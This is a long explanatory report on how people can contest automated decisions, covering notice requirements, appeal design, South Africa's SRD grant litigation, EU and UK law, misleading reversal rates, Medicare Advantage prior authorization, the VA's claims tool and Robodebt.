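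US lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's rules, they must give the specific main reasons or tell her how to request them, and it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her about her rights to get a free copy and dispute errors. These laws don't require the lender to list the facts in her favour.

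According to Lawfare, the US Constitution's Due Process Clause requires the government to give people understandable notice of its decisions. Lawfare adds that people should be able to raise relevant facts that the automated process left out. For instance, if the legal test for a disability benefit is medical necessity, an applicant should not be limited to the factors the software considers. The workshop made its recommendations in response to an executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025, but the constitutional duty doesn't depend on that order.

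### Secrecy, gaming and cost

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret excused it from telling the woman more. The Court's approach weakens this objection, because an explanation she can understand doesn't have to include the formula. If a company claims that even the explanation would reveal a secret, the dispute can go to closed proceedings, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A public office can avoid much of the problem when it buys a system. Lawfare recommends contracts that require suppliers to support challenges and bar them from using trade secrecy to obstruct them.

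People who understand a model may also learn to manipulate it. Huang and Grote accept this, and add that those who are already well off may be best placed to do so. The risk depends on what the office discloses. A claimant can't change an employer's pay record just because she learns that the office relied on it, but she could more easily change how or when she files a claim if she knew that this affected her score. The benefits office can describe such details of its screening model in general terms only, provided that it never uses them as the reason for a suspension and fully discloses the evidence it does use. If the model makes the decision alone, the office can't so easily separate those details from the evidence.

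What-if access carries a related risk, because someone with unlimited queries might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Limiting queries reduces that risk but also makes a claimant less likely to find the error, which is one reason to provide a case worker.

The remaining objection is cost. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training several models and answering every submission could be a burden, but question whether an organisation should automate a decision if it can't support challenges to it. At the benefits office the burden looks modest. If all 3,070 claimants whose payments it suspends each year replied to a good notice, reviewing the replies at 30 each would cost about 92,000. At 900 for each wrongful suspension, the replies would cover that cost if they prevented 103 of the 1,470 wrongful suspensions.

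## Designing an appeal that can reverse a decision

A good notice lets the claimant see that the pay record belongs to someone else. Whether she gets her money back depends on the appeal, meaning her request that the office reconsider its decision. Suppose that she was in hospital when the letter came, and learns about it only when her payment fails to arrive on 8 June. Two offices might handle her appeal like this:

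| | Weak procedure | Strong procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | She must use an online form, and borrows a phone to do so on 15 June | She phones on 8 June, and a member of staff writes down her appeal |
| Payments meanwhile | Stay stopped | Resume the next day |
| Proof | She has to prove that she doesn't work at Northgate Bakery | The office has to show that the record is hers |
| Evidence | The form accepts no documents | She gives her national insurance number and can send anything else she has |
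| Who decides | A colleague of the first reviewer, who rereads the file | An officer from another team, who compares the numbers and phones the bakery |
| Answer | 28 September: "Your appeal was unsuccessful" | 15 June: a letter explaining that the record belongs to another person |
| Remedy | None | The office cancels the suspension, pays what it owes and removes the record |
| If she loses | Nothing more she can do | A free appeal to an outside tribunal |

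The weak procedure leaves her without money for 16 weeks and then upholds the mistaken decision. Still, most of its features have some merit.

### Filing an appeal and being paid meanwhile

Online forms are cheap to process, and people can fill them in at any hour. But an office that accepts only online appeals excludes claimants who have no phone or can't use the form, and these are often the people who most need the benefit. Appeals by phone, by post and in person cost more per case, but only some claimants will use them. A relative or adviser should also be able to appeal on a claimant's behalf, with the claimant's recorded consent so that nobody can take over the claim.

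A short deadline for appeals keeps the evidence fresh and lets the office close its files, but it also excludes people who are too ill to meet it or who spend three weeks finding an adviser. A reasonable compromise is a few months, with extensions for a good reason. Errors that the office can confirm from its own records, such as a mismatched national insurance number, need no deadline.

Pausing the decision during the appeal protects eligible people and costs the office money when the claimant turns out to be ineligible. Let q be the chance that a person who appeals is eligible, h the harm of a week without payments to an eligible claimant, and c the cost of a week's payments to an ineligible one. Payments should continue if:

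q × h > (1 − q) × c

The office suspends 3,070 people a year, 1,470 of them wrongly. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, q is 48%, and payments should continue as long as h is more than about 1.1 times c. Eligible people have more reason to appeal, though. If 60% of eligible claimants and 20% of ineligible ones appeal, they file 882 and 320 appeals respectively. Then q is 73%, and payments should continue even if h is only 0.4 times c, and h is far higher than that for a family that can't pay its rent.

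Some ineligible people will appeal just to get a few more weeks of money. Deciding quickly limits what they gain. The office could also reclaim the payments, but then an honest claimant who loses ends up in debt, so the office should warn her of this when she appeals and let her decline the money. In other settings, such as when a bank refuses a loan, there may be no payments to continue during an appeal, so a quick decision matters even more.

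### Proof, evidence and the person who decides

Asking the claimant to prove that she doesn't work at a bakery is asking her to prove a negative. The office received the record, linked it to her and wants to stop her income because of it, so it should have to show that the link is right. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that starts a review from evidence that reverses a decision. Her statement that the record isn't hers should be enough to start a review, and the office's failure to connect her with it should be enough to reverse the decision. The argument for putting the burden on claimants is that they know their own lives, and an office can't easily find cash earnings that nobody declared. That justifies asking her for documents she can reasonably get, but not treating a database entry as true until she disproves it.

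New evidence matters more in an appeal than a new reviewer. If all 1,470 wrongful suspensions come from other people's records, and nobody can tell this from the file, a second reviewer with the same file would reverse none of them. Rerunning a model would be no better, because the same data normally produce the same score.

The original reviewer knows the case and could answer fastest, but she would be judging her own work. A colleague on her team may be reluctant to embarrass her. An officer from another team is more independent, particularly if he records his own view before he sees hers. He also needs to be able to phone the bakery for evidence, and to correct the record and restart the payments himself, because the first team could ignore a recommendation.

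### Time limits, remedies and challenges to the system

Missing the time limit for deciding an appeal should have a consequence for the office. If payments continue until the office decides, it bears the cost of any delay. If payments have already stopped, the office could restore them automatically after, say, three weeks without a decision. Staff might then rush out refusals to meet the limit, so the office should have a sample of refused appeals decided again.

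The written answer should respond to what she said. "Your earnings exceed the limit" repeats the decision, whereas "we compared the two numbers and they differ" shows that someone considered her objection. Besides reversing the suspension, the remedy has to detach the record from her claim, or next month's check will flag her again.

An outside tribunal has no savings target and no mistake of its own to defend. It is also slower and more expensive, which is a reason to give the office a quick chance to correct itself first. A tribunal protects claimants more if its decisions bind the office than if it only issues recommendations.

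None of this changes the rule that attached the stranger's record. If the office links records by name and date of birth, every claimant with a common name has to win her own appeal, perhaps more than once. A group challenge, in which an organisation or many claimants together dispute the rule itself, can address the cause. But group challenges can be slow, as a long-running South African case shows.

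### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants with fixed rules, not a learned model. It searches government databases, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks banks how much money each applicant's accounts received that month. More than R624 disqualifies the applicant, whatever the money was for.

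According to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*, SASSA rejected 3.3 million applications in the grant's early months in 2020, 2.1 million of them because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance database. SASSA later said that up to 85% of those 2.1 million rejections, or about 1.8 million, may have been wrong.

The rules on appeals made such errors very hard to correct. According to the North Gauteng High Court's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), a rejected applicant had 90 days to appeal, and could do so only online, to a tribunal whose members the Minister of Social Development appointed. She could not submit anything she had not included in her application, and the application form had no room for extra documents. In an opinion piece for Daily Maverick, two staff members of a legal centre that took part in the case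 imagine someone who fails the bank check because she collected her relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral. The funeral bill would explain the deposits, but under these rules the tribunal could not consider it.

Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the whole system, and in January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour. He held that "income" means money a person receives regularly, so gifts and one-off payments don't count. He declared the bank and database checks invalid, and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He also opened the appeal to new evidence by deleting the word "not" from the sentence about what an appellant may submit.

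The government had already conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow, and it promised a wider one as part of its defence. According to Business Day (2024), its lawyer argued that a wide appeal could correct any error in the checks. Jason Brickhill, for the campaigners, replied that the government had to repair the underlying databases. Twala agreed, calling it absurd to expect applicants to update the government's records. He also thought that correcting errors on appeal would take too long for people who need the money for food.

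In March 2023, 14 million people applied and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) approved 8.3 million, leaving 5.7 million without the grant. If a tenth of them appealed and each appeal took 20 minutes, the appeals would take 190,000 hours, or a year's work for about 120 people. But SASSA repeats its checks every month, and handling that many appeals each month would require more than 1,400 staff. Appeals with new evidence could help many people, but they are too expensive to replace accurate data.

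*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners also told the Supreme Court of Appeal that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed. These are one side's figures, and a high failure rate would be expected if most appellants were ineligible. A 2021 research estimate that the campaigners cited in the High Court suggests otherwise. It put the number of eligible people whom the checks wrongly rejected at 4.5 million out of 13 million, or 35%, possibly almost all rejections at the time. If that were even roughly right, a working appeals process would have reversed far more than 1% of the decisions appealed. However, the estimate was based on the age of the data and how often people change jobs, not on checks of individual cases.

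The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* gives both sides' arguments. For the National Treasury, Gilbert Marcus said that any system of public benefits needs checks against fraud, that none is perfect, and that the High Court had intruded on the government's power to decide spending. He said the campaigners' demands would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion, depending on how far the grant and the income threshold rose. That is not an estimate of the cost of better appeals. Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and its parent department, said that about 15 million people were in the system and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis".

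That is a good argument against having staff decide every application, but the campaigners hadn't asked for that. Brickhill said in-person applications would be an extra option for the minority who can't apply online. One judge also asked why SASSA offices could not help people too poor to buy a phone. Marcus pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. Van Eeden accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. This answer is weak if the appeal is the one the High Court examined, because applicants could not submit the documents that would show the information was wrong.

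The government has a stronger objection to the remedy. GroundUp's *SRD Grant Future In Spotlight As Treasury Challenges Court Order* (2025) reports that the Treasury warned in its appeal papers that the order would remove the bank and database checks at once and leave the grant open to fraud. The Treasury asked for at least 12 months to respond if it lost. A court could meet this concern by keeping the checks for a limited period and treating a match as a reason to ask the applicant for an explanation.

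The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled when the Department of Social Development later briefed Parliament, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The High Court's order has no effect in the meantime, as Daily Maverick (2026) explained before the hearing. The campaigners went to court in 2023, so their challenge has already taken more than three years. Even if they won completely, people would still have to lodge appeals online, because Twala's order lets them apply at a SASSA office but doesn't change the rule for appeals.

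### Complaints and outside review under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires many of these design choices when online platforms remove a post or suspend an account, often automatically. Platforms, except those run by small companies, must let users complain electronically for free for at least six months after a decision, and they can't decide those complaints by automated means alone. Users can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, which charges them little or nothing and normally has 90 days to decide. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless she clearly acted in bad faith.

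Users bring far more challenges to the platforms themselves than to outside bodies. According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems since 2024, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or about 30%. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Neither percentage is an error rate for all moderation, because people choose which decisions to challenge.

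Compliance is the weak point, since the outside bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, reported in 2025 that it had overturned platforms' decisions in more than three-quarters of its first roughly 1,500 rulings. But that count includes cases it decided for the user by default because the platform never sent the disputed content, so it partly measures platforms' failure to cooperate. The default rule is still sensible, because without it a platform could block an appeal by withholding the evidence. A benefits tribunal could adopt the same rule for an office that doesn't produce its file.

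Platforms can also repeat South Africa's mistake in their own complaint systems. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the Act because their appeals didn't appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence.

### What people want from an appeal

In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest process. Their reasons included a better chance of winning, being treated with dignity, and having someone properly understand their situation.

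Experiments have had mixed results on whether an appeal makes the original decision seem fairer. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan decision with or without explanations, human oversight and a way to contest it. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Kristen Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against automated moderation, and none made people see the decisions as fairer or feel more in control than having no appeal. Many participants used their appeals to object to the automation or to the platform's inconsistency, which a review of one decision couldn't address.

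The two experiments used different settings, and people may expect a bank to take an appeal more seriously than a social network would. All three studies measured opinions about hypothetical or simulated decisions. Those opinions are useful for choosing between procedures that correct errors equally well, but people might also give high ratings to a patient and courteous officer who never reverses a decision.

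### Scoring a system's contestability

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose measuring how well a system supports challenges. An organisation answers a questionnaire about eight properties, and the answers combine into a single score from 0 to 1. Judged mainly by the High Court's account, the South African grant system would do as follows on each property:

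| Property | Scale | South African grant |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0 none, 1 approximate explanations, 2 a model that is understandable in itself | 2, because the checks are simple rules |
| Openness to challenges | 0 nobody, 1 experts only, 2 a broad range of people | 2, because any rejected applicant or her representative may appeal |
| Traceability | Five parts, such as error tracking, each 0 to 2 | Needs SASSA's internal records |
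| Safeguards against harm during a challenge | 0 none, 1 present | 0, since the judgment describes none |
| Adaptivity | 0 never changes, 1 reacts to challenges, 2 learns continuously | 0 for the database checks, or 1 if changes after lawsuits count |
| Audits of contestability | 0 none, 1 internal, 2 independent | Needs SASSA's internal records |
| Ease of challenging | Ten yes-or-no items, such as help, languages and time limits | Yes for help, given the kiosks and call centres; the rest need checking |
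| Quality of explanations | Ten statements that users rate from 1 to 5 | Needs a survey of applicants |

The exercise is useful as a checklist because it identifies four things SASSA would have to investigate or publish before anyone could complete the score. It also exposes a problem, because the system gets full marks for explainability and openness even though its appeal excluded the evidence that could have changed the result. Someone who was holding money for a funeral could understand the explanation "More than R624 arrived in your account", but it wouldn't help them.

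Part of the difficulty is that the eight properties describe features of a system, not what happens to people who use it. Moreira and colleagues do include results in their formal definition of contestability, which has three parts:

contestability = α × (explanations people can act on) + β × (challenges can change a decision or the system) + γ × (lowest success rate of any group)

The Greek letters are weights. Taking the lowest success rate stops good results for one group from hiding bad ones for another. If 30% of online appeals succeed but only 5% of postal appeals do, the formula uses 5%. But this success rate isn't among the eight properties in the questionnaire. Even if it were, a low rate could mean that appeals don't work or that few decisions are wrong. To tell which, an office would have to file test appeals with known answers, just as it plants known errors among its reviewers'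 cases. And since organisations complete the questionnaire themselves, an office with a weak appeal process can give itself a generous score.

### Legal rights to reconsideration

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

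The word "solely" could have made this right easy to avoid, because a company might have one organisation calculate a score and another formally decide. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed that loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. In that case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. Under the ruling, someone in her position can contest the score with the agency that calculated it, as well as the refusal with the bank, which may know little about how the score was calculated.

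In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would replace the opening right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a list of when organisations may use them. It would keep the right to contest a decision, but would let a company argue that automation is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

The United Kingdom has already gone further in that direction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in most circumstances. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People now have less protection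 against automation and depend more on the quality of the appeal.

Neither law sets many requirements for that quality. An organisation normally has a month to tell someone what it has done about their request, and can take two more if necessary, for instance because the request is complex. But the laws don't specify how independent the human must be or whether payments continue in the meantime. Like the right to an explanation, Article 22 may not apply where reviewers genuinely make the decisions, so the claimant may have to rely on the appeal rights in ordinary benefits law.

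### Burden, cost and false comfort

One objection is that appeals shift the work of correcting errors onto the people least able to do it. A claimant who is ill or has no phone may give up, while one with an educated relative is more likely to win. Better ways to appeal and free advisers reduce this problem but don't remove it. The office should therefore correct any errors it can confirm itself, without waiting for an appeal, as HMRC eventually did when it automatically restored thousands of Child Benefit payments.

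The objection that a strong appeal costs too much is easier to answer. Suppose the benefits office receives the 1,202 appeals calculated earlier and spends 120 on each, four times the cost of a normal review, for a total of about 144,000. It reverses three-quarters of the 882 wrongful suspensions early enough to prevent half of the usual harm of 900 in each case, which saves about 298,000. It also wrongly reverses 10% of the 320 correct suspensions, at 1,500 each, which costs 48,000. The net benefit is about 106,000. Quickly rereading each file at 30 per appeal would cost only 36,000 in total, but if this reversed 1% of the wrongful suspensions, it would prevent only about 4,000 of harm, for a net loss of about 32,000.

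The hardest objection is that an appeal can lend legitimacy to a system that shouldn't exist. South Africa provides some evidence for this, since the government there defended checks it knew to be inaccurate partly by promising that a wider appeal would correct the errors. Green's criticism that human oversight provides a false sense of security also applies to appeals. Yet abolishing appeals would leave people with wrong decisions and no remedy while the argument about the system continues, and in South Africa the failure of individual appeals became part of the case against the whole scheme. An office can avoid false security by applying its limit on wrongful suspensions to the rate before any appeals. That rate is 48% at the benefits office, and no appeal procedure justifies accepting it.

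## Using appeals and complaints to find repeated errors

When the benefits office reverses the suspension caused by a stranger's pay record, it corrects only that claimant's file. The same fault has probably affected other claimants, and most of them won't appeal. To find these claimants, the office has to record why it reversed each decision and look for other cases with the same cause.

### Recording the cause of each reversal

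The officer who reverses a suspension should record the cause, the source of the data, the rule and model version involved, and the date of the original decision. The date matters because people appeal at different speeds, so wrong decisions made in a single week in April can lead to reversals all summer.

The easiest cause to record is "claimant sent new evidence", but this is often misleading. The claimant with the stranger's pay record won by giving her national insurance number, which the office already had. The form should therefore ask whether the office could have made the right decision with the information it held. When senior staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) review a decision, they can find either a "duty to assist" error, meaning that the department failed to help gather the evidence, or a difference of opinion (VA Office of Inspector General, 2024). Repeated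 duty-to-assist errors suggest a fault in how the department collects records, while differences of opinion suggest that staff apply the rules inconsistently.

A year of reversals at the benefits office might look like this:

| Cause | Reversals | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's record on the claim | 118 | Claims linked by name and date of birth alone |
| Right record, outdated figures | 61 | Other records from the same supplier |
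| Reviewer overlooked a document | 44 | Other claims with that kind of document |
| Evidence the office could not have had | 39 | Whether the notice should have asked for it |
| Office misapplied a rule | 7 | Every claim the rule affects |

The smallest group may be the most important, because a misapplied rule affects everyone it covers.

In two US health insurance cases, questioning a single payment decision exposed a fault in the insurer's system. Both cases come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit of private insurers that provide public health cover. In the first, an insurer refused to pay $668 for a cancer patient's radiation therapy because its system hadn't recognised the dates the insurer had authorised. The provider disputed the refusal, and the insurer paid and corrected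 the system. In the second, the auditors asked about a $108 bill for physical therapy, and the insurer discovered a programming fault that may have affected 163 more payment requests.

Complaints and phone calls belong in the same records as appeals. If a claimant phones to say she has never worked at a bakery and the clerk fixes her file on the spot, she has no reason to appeal, and the office won't learn what caused the error unless the clerk records it.

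### How many similar reversals should trigger an investigation

The office needs to decide in advance how many reversals will act as a trigger, and the right number depends on the cause. Suppose 50 payroll companies each pay about 2% of claimants. If the 118 reversals for mixed-up records are spread evenly, each company accounts for about 0.6 a quarter. A trigger of three reversals at one company in a quarter would produce four or five false alarms a year across the 50 companies, and a trigger of four would produce fewer than one.

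But a trigger of four reversals is slow. Suppose only 20% of wrongly suspended claimants appeal, and 90% of those who appeal win. Each reversal then represents about 1 / (0.2 × 0.9), or 5.6, wrongful suspensions, so around 22 people will have wrongly lost payments by the fourth reversal.

If an appeal or complaint reveals a software fault or a misapplied rule, that one case should be enough to trigger a wider check. The office doesn't need statistics to show that the error repeats, because the same software or rule applies to other claims. It can search for those claims the same day.

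### Why reversal rates mislead

Managers often judge a system by the share of appeals that succeed. To see what this measures, suppose that 5% of the rightly suspended claimants also appeal, and 5% of those win by mistake:

| | Wrongly suspended | Rightly suspended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspensions | 1,470 | 1,600 | 3,070 |
| Appeals | 294 | 80 | 374 |
| Reversals | 265 | 4 | 269 |

The true error rate for the office's suspensions is 48%, but neither of its reversal rates is close to that. The office reverses 72% of the suspensions that people appeal, which a critic could cite to argue that most suspensions are wrong. Those reversals make up only 9% of all suspensions, which the office could cite in its defense.

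If e is the true error rate, a and s are the shares of wrongly suspended people who appeal and who then win, and a′ and s′ are the same shares for rightly suspended people, then:

reversal rate = (e × a × s + (1 − e) × a′ × s′) / (e × a + (1 − e) × a′)

The error rate is only one of five quantities in the formula, so a change in the reversal rate may have nothing to do with errors:

| What changes | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | True error rate |
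|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 374 | 269 | 72% | 48% |
| The office halves its wrongful suspensions | 227 | 136 | 60% | 31% |
| Wrongly suspended people appeal half as often | 227 | 136 | 60% | 48% |
| Wrongly suspended people appeal twice as often | 668 | 533 | 80% | 48% |

An office can report the same drop in appeals whether it halves its errors or makes appeals harder to file. If it makes appeals easier to file, it will look worse because more people will appeal.

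Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 suspensions, 480 of them wrong. If 20% of the wrongly suspended people in one group appeal and only 5% in the other, the office will reverse about 86 decisions in the first group and 22 in the second. The group that finds it harder to appeal will seem to be treated better. A sudden rise in reversals within one group is still worth investigating, but a low number doesn't show that few decisions were wrong.

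### Checking people who did not appeal

The office cannot learn anything from appeals about the 2,696 suspensions that nobody challenged. It can draw a random sample of 400 of them, the same size as the audit sample it uses for monitoring, and have experienced staff decide them again. The staff should find about 174 wrong (43.5%), which suggests about 1,170 wrongful suspensions among people who did not appeal.

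The office should also recheck all 105 appeals it refused. In this example, 29 of them should have been granted. Adding these 29 and the 265 correct reversals brings the estimated total to about 1,470 mistaken suspensions, with a 95% range of roughly 44% to 52% of all suspensions.

The sample measures how common errors are, while an appeal can show exactly what went wrong in one case, sometimes with facts that staff would not have thought to check.

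### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

In Medicare Advantage, part of the US Medicare programme, private insurers cover mostly older people. Patients often need the insurer's approval, called prior authorization, before treatment. Insurers use AI in some of these reviews, but the published figures don't separate automated refusals from refusals by staff.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the latest full counts. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. That means insurers overturned about 9% of all refusals, almost the same share as in the invented benefits office example.

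KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer but less complete figures. In 2025 the largest insurers refused 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The newer figures cover fewer insurers and leave out urgent requests, so they don't show that insurers became stricter about appeals. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received.

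The high success rate shows that many patients had to appeal to get care their insurer eventually accepted they should have, but it doesn't prove that most refusals were wrong. Even if every refusal overturned in 2024 was a mistake and every one upheld was correct, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, depending on how many of those never appealed were wrong.

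The inspector general's audit narrows this range for an earlier year. The auditors drew a random sample of refusals by 15 large insurers in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked each refusal, and physicians examined the records where medical need was in doubt. The auditors estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed refusals that year too, so appeals can succeed that often even when the error rate is far below the benefits office's 48%.

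One reason for the gap is that people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Another is that the auditors judged each request on the records the insurer supplied, while a doctor who appeals can add a missing document. In such cases, the refusal may have been reasonable given the records the insurer had, but wrong given the patient's actual condition.

The 13% is also uncertain. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that it rests on 33 of 247 refusals, which gives a rough 95% range of 9% to 18%. In some of the 33, the insurer had applied its own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and Medicare's guidance was too vague for the auditors to tell whether that was allowed. Insurers did approve 95% of requests in 2018, as their trade association, AHIP, said in its objection, but that doesn't help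 patients whose requests were wrongly refused. Insurers reversed only about 3% of the refusals in the audit, according to the Advisory Board (2022), so at least 10% of the audited refusals were wrong and were not reversed.

Figures for one service are more revealing than the overall rate. In June 2024, insurers overturned 95% of the appealed refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities, which care for people after a hospital stay. Patients and doctors had appealed 18% of all refusals for these facilities, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. ASHE reports that the overturn rates were much lower for long-term care hospitals (36%) and inpatient rehabilitation (43%). A review process whose refusals are almost always overturned on appeal needs investigating, even though nobody knows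 how many of the 82% that were not appealed were wrong.

The same report found that the contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers did the work themselves. On appeal, insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's refusals, which suggests that its higher refusal rate wasn't simply due to weaker requests. Insurers and contractors also refused 40% of requests from nursing home residents, compared with 11% of those from everyone else. The inspector general wants Medicare to collect data on every request, including the service and the contractor, so that it can routinely see such patterns.

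Success rates also depend on how the appeal works. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may make insurers more willing to reverse their refusals. Medicaid and Affordable Care Act plans have no such automatic outside review, and their insurers overturned 47% and 43% of appealed refusals, respectively, in 2025.

### The veterans' claims tool

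The VA introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support in December 2021. It collects a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary for the staff member who decides the claim. It also assesses whether there is enough evidence, and orders a medical examination if there isn't. If it wrongly treats a file as complete, the claim reaches staff without a necessary examination, which is a duty-to-assist error.

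In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (2026) found that recorded errors in gathering evidence increased about fivefold as the VA's automation tool spread. The VA replied that there is no evidence that the tool causes errors, and that it had found more errors because there were more appeals.

That explanation is partly right. The VA records these errors only when a veteran challenges a decision, often through a higher-level review, in which a more senior employee reconsiders the same file without new evidence. Hennings (2026), in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, gives the number of these reviews up to fiscal 2025:

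| | Fiscal 2021 | Latest year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded evidence-gathering errors | Over 66,000 | Over 329,000 (2026) | 5 times |
| Higher-level reviews | 115,835 | 283,975 (2025) | 2.5 times |
| Share of reviews sent back | 23% | 35% (2026) | 1.5 times |

Reviews grew by 30% in fiscal 2025. If they grew by 30% again in 2026, there were about 370,000 that year, 3.2 times as many as in 2021. Errors per review would then have risen by about 56%, close to the rise in the share of reviews sent back. On this estimate, the growth in reviews explains most but not all of the fivefold increase in errors. The adjustment is rough because one claim can cover several medical conditions, and the VA may count errors by condition.

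The share of reviews sent back is better evidence, because more reviews don't automatically raise it. The VA's press secretary did not address that share when reporters asked about it. Still, a rising share doesn't identify the tool as the cause, because several other things changed in the same years:

- A 2022 law, the PACT Act, brought in a large number of claims about toxic exposure, which may be harder to document.
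- Reviewers may have become readier to find fault. Hennings interprets the rising share of reviews that veterans win in this way.
- Staff have been under pressure to clear a backlog. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* quotes an appeals board employee who describes "very basic errors" in recent cases.
- The VA has lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, a member of Congress said in FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

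There is direct evidence that the tool makes some mistakes. Employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool misses important details. In a 2025 case, an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's records. The VA had refused his asthma claim without an examination. But staff who search files by hand also miss things, and nobody has published a comparison of the two methods. A congressional aide's claim that the errors "can be directly attributed" to the tool is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

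The VA also points to its own quality checks, which found nearly 94% of sampled decisions accurate, the best result in two years. That sample includes approvals, so the error rate among refusals could be higher. For example, if a third of the decisions were refusals and they contained all the errors, about 18% of refusals would be wrong.

To settle the question, the VA would have to record whether the tool handled each claim and whether the tool or a person made each error. Because the VA introduced the tool for some conditions and offices before others, it could compare how their error rates changed. If the share sent back rose from 23% to 35% for conditions the tool handles, and from 23% to 33% for the rest, the tool would plausibly account for only two points of the 12-percentage-point rise.

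Even that comparison would cover only veterans who asked for a review. A better test would send a random share of suitable claims to staff who gather the evidence by hand, and check samples from both groups against the original records. If 6% of the manual files lacked something essential and 9% of the automated ones did, samples of about 1,200 in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The VA should do this soon, because it plans to use the tool for 90% of claims by the end of 2027, which would leave few others for comparison.

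### How Robodebt survived its losses

In Medicare Advantage and at the VA, nobody has the right data to find repeated errors. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, continued even though officials had plenty of evidence that it was unlawful.

Robodebt used a fixed rule, not a learned model. It took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported no earnings. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income. Unless people could explain the difference, the government demanded money back and added a 10% fee.

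People could challenge these debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), as summarised by Kyrou (2024) in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, found that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging to establish a debt, and about 114 that accepted it. The department running the scheme therefore lost on this point in about four out of five of these decisions.

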